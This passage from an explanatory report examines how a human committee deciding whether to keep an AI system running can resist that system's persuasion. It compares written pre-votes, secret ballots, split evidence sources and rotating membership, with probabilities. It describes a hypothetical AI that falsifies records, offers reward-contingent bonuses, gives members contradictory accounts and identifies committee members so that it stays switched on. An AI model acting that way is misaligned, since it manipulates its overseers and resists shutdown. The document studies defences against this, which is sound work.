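Writing something down also makes people stick to it. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard ran a version of Asch's line experiment in which some participants wrote down their answer before they heard the others. These participants gave in to the majority much less, even when nobody else would see what they had written. This protects a doubter, but a member whom the persuader reached first may hold on just as firmly to a false belief. So it is best to ask members for a written judgment before the system presents its case, and another afterwards.

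The drawback depends on which vote counts. If only the first counts, members can't learn from one another, and the committee loses the gains from discussion described earlier. If only the last counts, the majority can wear down a doubter, and the first vote merely leaves a record that this happened.

One solution is to hold a vote before the discussion and another after it, and to keep the system running only if every member approves both times. When the persuader always has a strong case, it wins approval from all five members in the first vote 59% of the time. Discussion can only lower that figure, because a refusal in the first vote is final, while a member who approved may learn something that changes her mind. If only the second vote counted, and the majority always persuaded the doubters to approve, the figure would rise to 99%.

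The drawback is that if a member votes against a safe system because they misread a table, the others can no longer correct the error through discussion. The organization would need some other way to fix such mistakes, for example by holding a new vote after someone outside the committee has checked the disputed fact.

### Secret ballots

As the groupthink cases suggested, a secret ballot helps members who hide their doubts but not those who believe the persuader. It also stops anyone from rewarding or punishing a particular vote.

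A secret ballot hides less than it appears to under a unanimity rule, because if the proposal passes, everyone knows that every member voted for it. A persuader can also get around the secrecy by promising a reward that depends on the result, such as a bonus for the whole team if the system stays on. It can keep that promise without seeing any votes, and when each member has a veto, each knows that her own vote could deprive everyone of the reward.

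Secret ballots hide useful information too. If the count is four to one, the committee knows that somebody has a doubt but not whom to ask about it. The doubter may be the only member who has noticed a gap in the logs. Anonymous written reasons would recover some of this information, but in a group of five the others can probably guess who wrote them.

Members can get much of the benefit of a secret ballot by writing down their votes and revealing them at the same moment. Nobody can follow anybody else's lead, and everyone can then question the dissenter. This is probably better for a committee whose members trust each other, while a secret ballot makes more sense if members have reason to fear their boss.

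### A different source for each member

Giving each member her own source of evidence addresses what went wrong at Bybit. A persuader who falsifies one source then misleads one member instead of all of them. This works only if the persuader doesn't control the sources, and members may still misread them in the same way. If members talk before they vote, a confident member can lead the others to disregard their own evidence.

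Whether dividing evidence among members makes them more likely to miss a danger depends on what reveals the danger. Suppose an unsafe system leaves three records, each with an independent 50% chance of revealing the danger to its reader. If three members read one record each and any of them can stop the system, they will miss the danger 12.5% of the time. One person reading all three records would miss it just as often.

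But separating members' information fails when a danger shows only in a comparison of two records. For example, the activity log might show that the system was idle at night, while the electricity meter shows that the machines were working hard. Three members who each see one record and vote without talking will always miss the discrepancy.

An organization can avoid that by giving each member a different pair of the three records. Each pair then has a reader who can spot a contradiction, and no record reaches the whole committee. If the persuader falsifies one record, two members have a genuine record to compare it with and the third never sees it. With more records, the number of pairs grows quickly, so the members would eventually have to pool what they know, which they can do after writing down their first votes.

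### Undisclosed and rotating membership

The Drift attackers needed months to build trust with the right people. An organization can make this harder by not announcing who will decide, or by changing the members often. Both give a persuader less time to study particular members, tailor arguments to them or offer them something.

Suppose a platform draws a new council of five each month from 20 qualified staff, and any two members can approve a change. A persuader who has won over two of the 20 will have both on the council only about 5% of the time. If the council were fixed, the persuader could concentrate on two of its members from the start.

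Rotation protects less well if the persuader can find out who is serving and wait until both people serve together. Over a year of monthly draws, the chance of that happening at least once is about 48%. Rotation therefore works better when the membership is also secret, or when the persuader can't choose the date of the vote.

Neither measure helps against a message that would convince anybody. A system that talks to all 20 staff every day can win their trust without knowing which five will vote. It may also be able to identify the five, since people who ask unusually detailed questions about its behaviour are likely to be on the committee.

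New members know less about the system than old ones, so they may depend more on its explanations. They have also had less time to notice changes in its behaviour. Members who don't know each other's identity can't compare what the system told them, so a persuader that gave them contradictory accounts is less likely to get caught. An organization could have a coordinator collect their written evidence and circulate it without names, but all of it would then pass through one person, and the persuader would benefit from identifying them.
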